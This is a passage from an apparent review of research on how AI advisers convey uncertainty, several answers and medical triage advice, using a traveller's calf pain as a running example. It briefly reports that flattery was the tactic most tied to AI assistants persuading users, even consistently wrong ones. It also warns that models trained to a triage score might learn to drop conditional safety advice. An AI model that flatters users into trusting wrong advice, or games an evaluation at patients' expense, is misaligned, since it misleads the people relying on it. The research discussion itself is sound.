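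Once participants learned whether the reply was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust, while the correctness of the reply had a very large effect. Trust rose by about 0.5 points if the reply was right and fell by 1.4 if it was wrong. Confidence indicators can still be useful before people know the right answer. The traveller, for example, will have to decide what to do long before anyone scans the calf.

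Trust also dropped further after a high-confidence error than after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to keep confidence indicators conservative, since people felt let down by confident mistakes. Part of the larger drop may reflect a higher starting point, because high-confidence indicators had raised people's opinions beforehand. If a designer takes the advice too far and marks every answer "low confidence", the system will never make a confident mistake, but its label will be as uninformative as a disclaimer.

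The experiment measured only participants' impressions. The effects were small, but participants had no decision to make and could not click on the sources, so indicators may have a larger effect on people who have a reason to use them.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

An AI's answer can replace the user's own doubt, which might have led them to ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people.

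Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to an AI model that the researchers had chosen because it got almost all of these questions wrong.

People declined to answer 17% to 44% of the time without the AI, depending on the experiment and on whether money was at stake, and 1% to 8% of the time with it. When no money was at stake, people without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with only 9.2% for people with it. The AI group got fewer right despite attempting more, so some people must have gotten questions wrong that they would have gotten right without the AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

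In three of the experiments, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer. Under that rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In the third experiment, which reminded people of the rule before every question, those with the AI declined 8% of the time and were right 16% of the time. They were wrong the other 76% of the time, losing an average of 36 cents over six questions. Those without the AI declined 41% of the time and were right 27% of the time, losing about 3 cents on average. The payments made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but most still gave a wrong answer rather than decline.

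Letting people choose whether to consult the AI made little difference. When its advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in some search engines, they declined to answer 1% of the time without payments and 7% with them.

People would do better with a good system than these figures suggest. Marcoccia and colleagues checked newer models, which all failed the hardest question but often got the others right. Giving up an answer of "I don't know" is sensible when the AI's advice is usually correct, but the experiments did not test that case. They also did not vary how sure the AI sounded, so they cannot show whether a hedge would have preserved people's doubt.

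These experiments do show how much a single answer can keep people from looking further. A traveller who doesn't know why their calf hurts may mention it to a pharmacist or look up causes. If a chatbot has told them it is a strain, they may feel the question is settled. The reply itself would therefore need to express doubt, because users cannot be relied on to supply it themselves.

### Trust, satisfaction and better decisions

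First-person hedges made people less keen to use the fictional search engine but more accurate. The loss of trust was not necessarily bad, since the system was right on only half of its yes-or-no questions, no better than a coin toss. Participants did better when they relied on it less, and those who never saw it did best. Impersonal hedges produced the strongest desire to use the system but led to fewer correct answers than first-person ones, so a designer who had measured only that desire would have chosen the impersonal hedges.

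Lower trust would not help users of a more reliable system. On the questions that the AI got right, people who saw its answers without hedges were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people who had no AI. Anything that makes users less likely to accept correct answers therefore lowers their accuracy. Trust is useful when it rises and falls with the quality of the advice, and an average trust rating cannot show whether it does.

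Expressing some doubt can also raise trust. In a 2025 study, Xu, Song and Lee had 156 people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a language model whose replies expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance were highest with medium uncertainty. The blunt "I'm not sure" in the medical experiment may therefore have been stronger than necessary. But a word game involves little danger, and tentative suggestions may suit a game in which players look for possible connections between words.

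Answers that expressed medium uncertainty did best regardless of how accurate the AI was. A designer who relied on these results alone might have the system sound moderately unsure about everything. Users would be satisfied, but they could no longer tell from its wording which answers to check. Xu and colleagues recommend putting accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks.

Leaving out doubtful details can also increase trust. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 people AI answers that contained some inaccurate details. Different versions highlighted the doubtful parts, removed them, or made them vaguer, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". People trusted the versions with the doubtful parts removed or made vaguer more than the others, and thought the answers were just as good.

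For false details about someone's life, this is reasonable, since the edited answer contains fewer errors and deserves more trust. An alternative hypothesis is different, because it can be improbable and still belong in the answer. If a system removed everything with less than a 10% chance of being true, it would delete the clot and leave a trustworthy-looking reply about a strain. Blurring has a similar risk. "You have a minor leg problem or something that needs attention" is almost certain to be true, but it is evasive. Readers' ratings may not reveal either problem, because readers never saw the missing information.

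In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a good record gave an assistant no advantage. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants. Users who never find out whether the advice was right can go on trusting a bad adviser, and designers will not learn of the problem from those users' ratings.

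Even with feedback, an average rating can hide rare but disastrous errors. Suppose a hundred travellers get the single answer "You've strained your calf," but five of them have a blood clot. The other 95 recover and give the answer 4.5 stars out of 5, while the five with clots later give it 1 star, so the average is 4.3. If an answer that ranks the possible causes worries people a little and all hundred give it 4.2, a designer who goes by ratings will choose the single answer, even though it led five people with clots to rest.

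People's reports of their own behaviour are not a safe substitute for observing it. In the medical experiment, participants who saw AI replies said they had used the AI's linked sources for 64% to 72% of their answers, depending on the group, but they had clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

A better test records what people decide, separately for right and wrong answers. Participants who saw the fictional search engine without hedges accepted 67% of its wrong answers and 88.5% of its right ones. A new wording that made people accept fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones would be an improvement even if satisfaction fell. For calf pain, the test would count how many people decide to see a doctor, both among those with warning signs and among those without.

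## Experiments that show users several answers

Adding "I'm not sure" to an answer casts doubt on it without offering an alternative, and people in the multiple-choice experiments who doubted the model's answer usually failed to find a better one. Designers can instead show users the alternatives. Researchers have tried showing several replies from one model, advice from several AI systems, a list of the answers that a statistical method cannot rule out, and evidence about each answer with no recommendation.

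### Several replies from one model

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Most chatbots show only one. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when people see more than one.

The 252 participants, from the US and the UK, first said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science. The right answer was the United Kingdom, which only about a fifth of people in a pilot study had known or guessed. Participants then read one, two or three short passages from ChatGPT and answered questions about them without looking anything up. Some passages named the UK and others wrongly named Germany, each with supporting details.

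The table shows how often people switched from a different answer to the AI's. Where the three passages disagreed, the AI's answer is the one that appeared in two of them.

| Passages | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed on the wrong answer, Germany, nearly everyone who had started with the right answer gave it up. A dissenting passage made people more willing to keep their own answer, but it lowered acceptance of the majority's answer by about the same amount whether that answer was right or wrong. The groups are small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. In these results, though, disagreement made people rely less on the AI without helping them tell when to rely on it.

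Lee and colleagues put more weight on a second result, that conflicting passages improved people's answers to the questions about the text. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages conflicted. A gain of about 0.13 standard deviations appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many passages were correct and whether the first one was. The gain was clear for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. In a simulation based on the same data, two passages did better than one at every level of model accuracy from 50% to 98%, while three generally did worse. Everyone answered the same question about Nobel prizes, so these results don't establish that two is the best number in general.

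Some participants said the conflict made them stop and read more carefully. Others did not know what to do, and one asked how anyone could know which passage was accurate. People who noticed the conflict often chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, or that matched what they already believed. Fluency is poor evidence of accuracy, because a model can also write fluently when it is wrong. Participants also considered the AI less capable when its passages conflicted. The study did not compare how much effort the different displays took.

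In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave 19 people, nearly all graduate students, one question each, such as who invented the lightbulb or how an engineer can keep a healthy work-life balance. Each person saw a single reply from GPT-4, ten replies, and another ten with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. Their ratings of workload, trust and how human the system seemed did not differs significantly between the displays. With 19 people, the study could have detected only large effects, and the researchers did not score whether anyone reached the right answer. They point out that reading ten replies properly must take more effort than reading one, so participants may not have read them all.

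In interviews, several participants took agreement between the replies as a sign of reliability. One said that if the main answer were always the same, they wouldn't even check Google. But getting ten replies from one model is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. One question was which of three unrelated women has an elder brother. Keira and Clarissa each have a brother, while Olive's sibling is a sister. Keira is the eldest child in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. The answer can only be Clarissa, yet eight of the ten replies reproduced in the paper start by naming Keira. Newer models should solve this puzzle, but any model can repeat a mistake it is prone to make.

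Repeated sampling is also an unreliable way to bring up a rare danger. Suppose 5% of a model's replies about the traveller's sore calf mention a blood clot. A set of two replies would mention the clot about 10% of the time, and a set of ten about 40%. Asking the model directly for dangerous causes that can't be ruled out would be quicker and safer.

### Advice from several AI systems

Different AI systems may make different mistakes, so consulting several could help people notice errors, but it could also pressure them to go along with the majority. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested both possibilities with 260 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site.

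Each participant made 50 yes-or-no predictions about one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each prediction, they gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple statistical model, that was right in 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o turned the tree's reasons into a short explanation.

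People's first answers were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the median rose from 64% to 68%. Three AIs had no clear advantage over one in the reoffending task, and five were not significantly better than one in any task.

Adding advisers helps less when they make the same mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three will be right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. But these decision trees had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes. AI systems trained on much the same text could have the same problem.

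Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of further improvement largely to close votes. When five AIs split four to one, people's final answers were still more accurate than their first ones in all three tasks. When they split three to two, accuracy did not improve and people became less confident. Some participants said disagreement confused them, though average ratings of confusion and of the burden of deciding did not differ significantly with the number of AIs. Participants had to pass a reading check on each AI's explanation. Without the check, they might have saved effort by skipping some of the advice, but they would have missed the information in it.

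The table shows how people with three AIs responded when the majority disagreed with their first answer.

| Task | Switched to a right majority, all three agreed | Switched to a right majority, two to one | Kept a right answer, all three agreed | Kept a right answer, two to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

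When one AI dissented from the majority, people were at least about twice as likely to keep a right answer if the majority was wrong, but much less likely to accept the majority's answer if it was right. Lee and colleagues' readers behaved similarly. With several AIs, however, some of the change was justified, because they are more likely to be right when they all agree than when they are split.

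It is therefore hard to say how much of the switching was giving in to the group and how much was a sensible use of evidence. One participant found repeated similar opinions "pressuring", while another thought in terms of a majority vote. Tsuchiya and Baba also tested whether people who felt more pressure switched more often, and found a significant correlation in only one of nine groups. With nine tests, there is a 37% chance of at least one such result even if no correlation exists. In a second study, with 88 more people, giving the AIs faces, names and a chatty style changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

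Voting also identifies only the most likely cause, but the traveller needs to know whether a dangerous one is still possible. If a strain has an 85% probability and a clot 5%, five good systems should all vote for a strain. Seeing a unanimous vote, the traveller would have no reason to compare their calves. A panel would help only if each system also named the dangers it could not rule out.

### Lists that contain the right answer at a chosen rate

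A designer can also have one model list several answers instead of collecting votes, keeping the list short when the case is clear and longer when it isn't. Conformal prediction chooses the length so that the list, called a prediction set, contains the right answer at a rate fixed in advance, such as 90%. It works with any model that scores the possible answers. Here is an invented example for calf pain with three possible causes.

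1. Collect past cases in which the true cause is known and which the model did not learn from. Suppose there are 19.
2. Give each case a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true cause. If it gave the true cause 85%, the score is 0.15. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 18th. Suppose it is 0.92.
4. For a new patient, list every cause that would have a score of 0.92 or less. These are the causes to which the model gives a probability of at least 8%.

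The 90% comes from ranking the new patient's score together with the other 19. If the new patient comes from the same population as the past ones, their score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places. The true cause is on the list whenever the score lands in the first 18 places, which happens 90% of the time. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer lists. It can fail if the new patients differ from the past ones, for example if the past cases come from a hospital and the new ones from a chatbot.

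For the traveller, the model's probabilities are 85% for a strain, 10% for other harmless causes and 5% for a clot, so the list includes the first two and leaves out the clot. The method is working as designed, because the 90% is an average over all patients. If clots account for 5% of cases, the lists can omit every clot and still include the true cause 90% of the time.

A designer could raise the rate to 95%, which means using the highest of the 19 scores. If that is 0.96, the list includes every cause with a probability of at least 4%, so the clot appears. But an average of 95% doesn't guarantee anything for people with clots. It would be better to set a separate cut-off for clots, using only past patients who had one, so that the clot appears on the list for 90% of the people who have it. However, it will also appear on many other people's lists. The designer has to decide whether that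 is worthwhile, because the ordinary method gives equal weight to a missed cramp and a missed clot.

A bare list of three causes would be evasive in the same way as the unranked list at the start. The reader can learn something from its length, since a clear case produces a shorter list, but still needs to know how the causes rank and what to do about each one.

Evidence that lists of possible answers help people is encouraging but limited. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which prediction sets made people more accurate at classifying images. In image classification, people choose from a fixed set of labels and can check each suggestion against the picture. A traveller can't tell by looking at their calf whether it contains a clot, so a list may help them less unless it comes with something they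 can check.

### Miller's case for evidence without a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that for some decisions an AI system should not recommend an answer. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, but never tells you the answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. He calls software that behaves like Prudence "evaluative AI".

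1. People often ignore good recommendations and follow bad ones. Adding explanations does not reliably help, because many people pay little attention to them.
2. One reason is that a recommendation fixes people's attention on a single hypothesis. It also takes away their control over which options to examine.
3. Good decision makers work differently. They use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, and then look for evidence for and against each.
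4. A tool that supplies this evidence for whichever hypothesis the person wants to examine would support the way they already think.
5. Such tools should therefore replace recommendations for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when a person is accountable and has time to think.

Miller allows the tool to narrow the options. In his example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diseases, and the doctor can look at the evidence on each. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind. The user uploads a skin image, picks one of seven diagnoses and sees the evidence for and against it.

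The third and fourth steps are the weakest for lay users. The research on good decision makers mostly concerns experts, who can think of plausible hypotheses unaided and know what the evidence means. Someone who has never heard of deep vein clots will not ask for evidence about them. Miller also notes that most of the studies showing that people ignore explanations tested members of the public on low-stakes tasks, so experts might make better use of explanations.

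The comparison between the two friends also combines two differences, because Bluster both gives an answer and hides doubt. People may dislike only the hidden doubt. A third friend could give an answer along with the evidence that would overturn it, such as "It's probably a strain, but a swollen calf would count against that." One study that Miller cites favours starting with a leading hypothesis. The trainee anaesthetists who made the best decisions quickly reached a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better.

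Miller concedes that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing evidence takes more mental effort than accepting a recommendation. In earlier experiments, people least liked the designs that made them think hardest, even though those designs reduced over-reliance. The audience's preference for Prudence may therefore not last once people have to weigh the evidence themselves.

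### Measuring the evidence for each hypothesis

To show evidence for and against a hypothesis, a system needs to measure it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

weight = log [ P(clue if the hypothesis is true) / P(clue if it is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. With logarithms to base 2, a weight of +1 doubles the odds and a weight of −1 halves them.

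Suppose the traveller's calf is swollen. As in the first example, 70% of clots come with swelling, but only 10% of strains and 10% of other harmless complaints do.

| Cause | Chance before | Swelling if this is the cause | Swelling if it isn't | Weight | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain | 85% | 10% | 30% | −1.6 | 65% |
| Other harmless causes | 10% | 10% | 13% | −0.4 | 8% |
| Blood clot | 5% | 70% | 10% | +2.8 | 27% |

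The fourth column takes an extra calculation because "not a strain" covers two other causes. Out of 100 travellers, 15 do not have a strain: 10 have another harmless complaint, which causes swelling in 1 of them, and 5 have a clot, which causes swelling in 3.5 of them. Swelling therefore occurs in 4.5 of the 15, or 30%. The ratio for a strain is 10% to 30%, or one third, and its base-2 logarithm is −1.6.

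The swelling counts strongly for a clot and clearly against a strain, yet a strain is still more than twice as likely. Someone who saw only the weights would probably pick the clot. That mistake would be harmless if it only sent the traveller to a doctor, but with a less dangerous rare disease it could lead to pointless tests. Le and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by choosing data in which each answer was equally common. A medical adviser can't do that, because some causes are more common than others and users need to know which. An honest display would have to include the chances, which would bring it close to making a recommendation.

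### Experiments on withholding the recommendation

In the main experiment by Le and colleagues, 302 lay people judged whether the price of each of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, was low, medium or high. They saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. The researchers chose six houses that a statistical model got right and six that it got wrong, and gave each group of participants different information from the model.

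| What participants saw | Chose the model's answer when it was wrong | Rejected it when it was right | Brier score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence on it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 | 17.9 |
| The evidence on the model's answer, but not the answer | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 | 18.6 |
| The evidence on all three prices, but not the answer | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 | 18.1 |

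The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matched their success, and lower is better. An answer given with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, and a person's score is the average over all the houses. People who saw evidence on all three prices had significantly better scores than either of the other groups, and took no longer. But the average in every group was worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by always giving 50% confidence, so people were still too confident.

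One objection to evaluative AI is that withholding a recommendation is unhelpful and leaves novices to do work they came to the adviser to avoid. The experiment gives this some support. The second group saw reasons without knowing which answer the reasons supported, and rejected 41% of the model's right answers. The third group, which saw evidence on every option, rejected 24%, compared with 18% for people who saw the recommendation. People did not take longer despite the extra work.

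Whether showing evidence on all three prices helps users depends on how accurate the model is. Compared with a recommendation, it lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 20.6 percentage points but raised the rejection of right ones by 6.6. If both mistakes count equally, the gain exceeds the loss only when the model is wrong at least 24% of the time. That threshold should be higher if some people who rejected a wrong answer then chose another wrong one. If the model is right nine times in ten, people would do better with the recommendation.

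In a smaller experiment, 95 people explained their choices. Those with evidence on all the prices referred to it more often than the other groups did, and noticed when two prices were about equally well supported. But the evidence came from the same model as the recommendation and could be wrong in the same way. For one house with a high price, the evidence pointed firmly to a medium price, and everyone in that group chose medium.

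Kornowicz got a less favourable result in a test with higher rewards. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. Accurate estimates could earn them up to £6. One group had no help, one saw a recommendation, one saw the evidence for and against, and one saw both the recommendation and the evidence. A fifth group had to press a button to see each side of the evidence, which is closest to Miller's idea that users should choose what to examine. This did not significantly improve decisions, and people used the evidence only superficially.

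The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Le and colleagues showed some evidence unprompted, whereas Kornowicz hid it until people asked. The income task also involved more than three times as many facts. It had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and a second hypothesis added little. Kornowicz made the test more realistic by paying more for each decision, but each person made only four decisions, a small sample of their judgement.

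Neither study shows that people did better because the recommendation was hidden. In the house price experiment, the successful group differed from the recommendation group in two ways, since they saw evidence on the alternatives and did not see the model's answer. A fourth group that saw both the model's answer and the evidence on all three prices would have separated the two effects, and would have been the closest match to the ranked answer about the calf. Kornowicz describes research by Lai and Tan in which highlighting the important words in a text helped people slightly, and adding the recommendation helped them further. This suggests that people can use evidence and a recommendation together.

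A designer could also ask users for their own hypothesis before showing them the AI's explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports experiments from 2026 in which people relied on an AI more if they saw its explanation before forming their own view. Asking first might reduce that effect. The adviser could ask the traveller, "What do you think caused it?", though not if asking would delay an urgent warning. The clinicians in those experiments did best when they saw the AI's prediction without any explanation, which fits poorly with Miller's proposal, since it should suit experts best.

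### Fixed choices and open conversation

None of these displays was a conversation. Lee and colleagues and Swoopes and colleagues gave people ordinary written replies, including some advice on an open question about work and life, but readers could not ask for more. The other experiments offered two or three fixed answers or a set of image labels. Even evaluative AI, which was first described in terms of a friend who discusses your ideas with you, was tested with buttons instead of discussion.

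This could make several answers look worse or better than they would in a chat. In a chat, a person confused by a three-to-two split could ask what the disagreement was about, and someone who wanted only the main answer could skip the rest. But people may ask only about the explanation they already favour, and a model may go along with them.

A larger difference is that participants with fixed choices already knew all the options, such as that a house might have a high price. The traveller may not know that a long flight can cause a blood clot, so for them much of the value of an alternative hypothesis is learning that it exists. Experiments that give everyone the full list of options cannot measure that benefit, or show whether people would pick out the right condition when a chatbot mentions several.

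## Medical advice to the public: a randomised trial and audits of triage

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom have to describe the problem without a fixed set of options to start from, read a reply that may name several conditions, and decide what to do. In a British trial that tested all three steps together, people's final answers left out much of the correct information the models could supply.

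### A trial with ten medical scenarios

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms in each scenario.

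Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group told to use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the AI users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the AI users named one, that would mean nearly half of the control group did. The control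 group was also more likely to name a serious "red flag" condition. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the control group did better because different kinds of people ended up in it. But the participants had no symptoms of their own and were passing on facts from a page, without the fear that might change how carefully a patient reads. They also earned only £2.25, and some may not have bothered to write down every condition they had considered.

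### Where the right answer gets lost

The researchers searched the conversations for the conditions each model mentioned. This shows how much was lost before the model's reply and how much was lost after it. The table gives the share of cases with at least one relevant condition.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
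| Model's replies to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, in 100 cases, the models named a relevant condition in 95 when tested alone, but mentioned one to participants in only 69. Participants then included one in their answer in at most 34. The drop after the model's reply (at least 35 cases) was therefore larger than the drop before it (26 cases).

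Part of the earlier loss came from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Some participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite an answer mainly about stress.

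The models made mistakes too. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two other conversations, the model gave a correct answer at first, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details.

The later loss is the most relevant to alternative hypotheses. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

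This is strong evidence that naming the right condition somewhere in a conversation is not enough. A lay reader has little basis for choosing between the conditions, as with the unranked list about the calf. The trial does not show how much it would have helped to rank the conditions or ask a question that distinguishes between them, because the researchers did not vary how the models presented the conditions. They could test this by repeating the trial with one group whose model ends by naming the most likely cause, the most dangerous one it can't rule out, and a sign that would change the advice.

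The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer models would probably choose the right level of care more often. But these models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own, so more medical knowledge could improve that result only a little. Asking better questions and writing clearer replies could help much more.

### A newer study in which the AI asks first

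A larger randomised study has since tested one remedy for incomplete descriptions. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, invited American users of the Fitbit app to discuss real symptoms with a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 13,917 people who completed a conversation between June 2025 and April 2026 each used one of five versions. The basic version let the user lead, as most chatbots do. Two versions worked through doctors' standard questions, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions. One of these updated its list of possible diagnoses after every message, and the other gave a list only at the end.

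All four interviewing versions produced more accurate lists than the basic one, by an average of about 28%. The list included the diagnosis participants reported getting from a doctor or other provider 77.5% of the time with the standard questions and 72.1% when the system chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. The version that gave a provisional list after every message was also more accurate than the basic one, so an adviser can offer a provisional answer while still asking questions, as in "This is probably a strain, but is the calf swollen?"

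The accuracy figures depend on the 1,228 people, out of 13,917, who reported a diagnosis. Some of them had lived with a chronic illness for years and may have described it unusually well. Breda and colleagues also counted a list as correct if the diagnosis was anywhere in the top five. In the British trial, people did badly at the next step, picking the right condition from several. The Fitbit study addresses the loss before the reply but did not measure what users concluded from the list or whether they sought the right care.

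### An audit of ChatGPT Health

Trials with users are slow. By the time the British results appeared in February 2026, newer models had replaced all three tested. User trials are also a poor way to study rare emergencies, because few users have one on any given day and researchers can't let those who do follow bad advice. An audit with written cases avoids both problems. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service within days of its launch in January and published the results the following month.

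The researchers wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had offered reassurance. The service had to choose one of four levels of care: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Doctors considered only one level correct in half the cases, but accepted either of two neighbouring levels in the other half, which were borderline cases such as a suspected clot in a deep vein.

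Among the cases with one correct level, the service did worst at the two extremes. It undertriaged 33 of 64 emergencies (52%), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. It also overtriaged 83 of 128 cases that needed only home care (65%), mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, and sent none of those patients to the emergency department.

The 64 emergencies were versions of only four written cases, each describing either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery, the service sent every patient to the emergency department. The 52% therefore mostly reflects errors on one kind of asthma attack and doesn't estimate the share of all emergencies that the service would miss.

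The explanations for the asthma cases are still worrying. In one, the service identified the patient's carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it because the patient could speak in full sentences. A reply that mentioned the danger but still advised waiting a day would have been little better.

The service's crisis warnings were also unreliable. A banner with a helpline appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases about suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. Users can learn little from such a warning about how serious their situation is.

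According to Pulse, a news site for British family doctors, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model. The objection about typical use has some force, because the researchers made the service answer with a single letter and did not let it ask questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that open conversation might produce more conditional advice, but argue that real users would do even worse because they leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

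### Scoring advice that depends on an "if"

The answer format mattered a great deal. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the audit's 60 basic cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows how often the models undertriaged the four emergencies when the researchers changed the format.

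| How the case was written | How the model had to answer | Emergencies undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| The audit's original wording | The audit's format, with a letter | 17% |
| A patient's own words | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| A patient's own words | One letter only | 21% |

The 50% looks similar to the result for ChatGPT Health, but the replies behind it were more helpful than the figure suggests. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically said that the symptoms fitted the condition and told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up when the body lacks insulin). They advised seeing a doctor that day, or going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two of the six models also sorted all the prose replies into the four levels, based only on the main recommendation. They rated these replies "within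 24 to 48 hours", which counted as missing an emergency.

About 60% of all prose replies advised more urgent care if something the model did not know turned out to be true. This advice resembles the ranked answer about the calf. A scoring system that ignores the conditional part penalises advisers for a sentence that could save the patient. Developers who trained a model to do well on such a test might teach it to leave that sentence out.

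These results do not show that the models were safe all along. A patient may not check, or may misread the result, and none of these tests included a patient. The models also wrote a new reply for each format, so some of the difference may come from real changes in their advice. In a separate test on another asthma case, the effect was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 prose replies but in none of the 25 replies where it had to give a letter.

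Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question which answers the audit counted as correct. Each scenario came in two versions, one with test results and one without, but the audit assigned both the same correct level of care. When a patient with a sore throat had a negative strep test, ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home every time. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16 replies, which the audit counted as errors. A doctor's visit may be excessive for most sore throats, but recommending one so that the patient can be tested is hardly a failure of reasoning.

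### Recovering a cost ratio from a model's choices

A model can send too few people to hospital because it cannot recognise emergencies, or because it recognises them but recommends hospital only when its confidence is very high. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the ChatGPT Health cases to separate these explanations. The main analysis left out the borderline cases, in which doctors thought the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant going to the emergency department at once.

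ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department unnecessarily. The other model families caught 94% to 100%, with false alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yet all the models the researchers tested ranked the cases well, with discrimination scores between 0.95 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. These models included GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI had named as the basis of the service. This suggests that much of the difference came from each system's threshold for sending patients to the emergency department.

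The researchers estimated the cost ratio implied by each model's choices in four steps.

1. They asked the model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or what to do.
2. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same case and asked for a recommendation.
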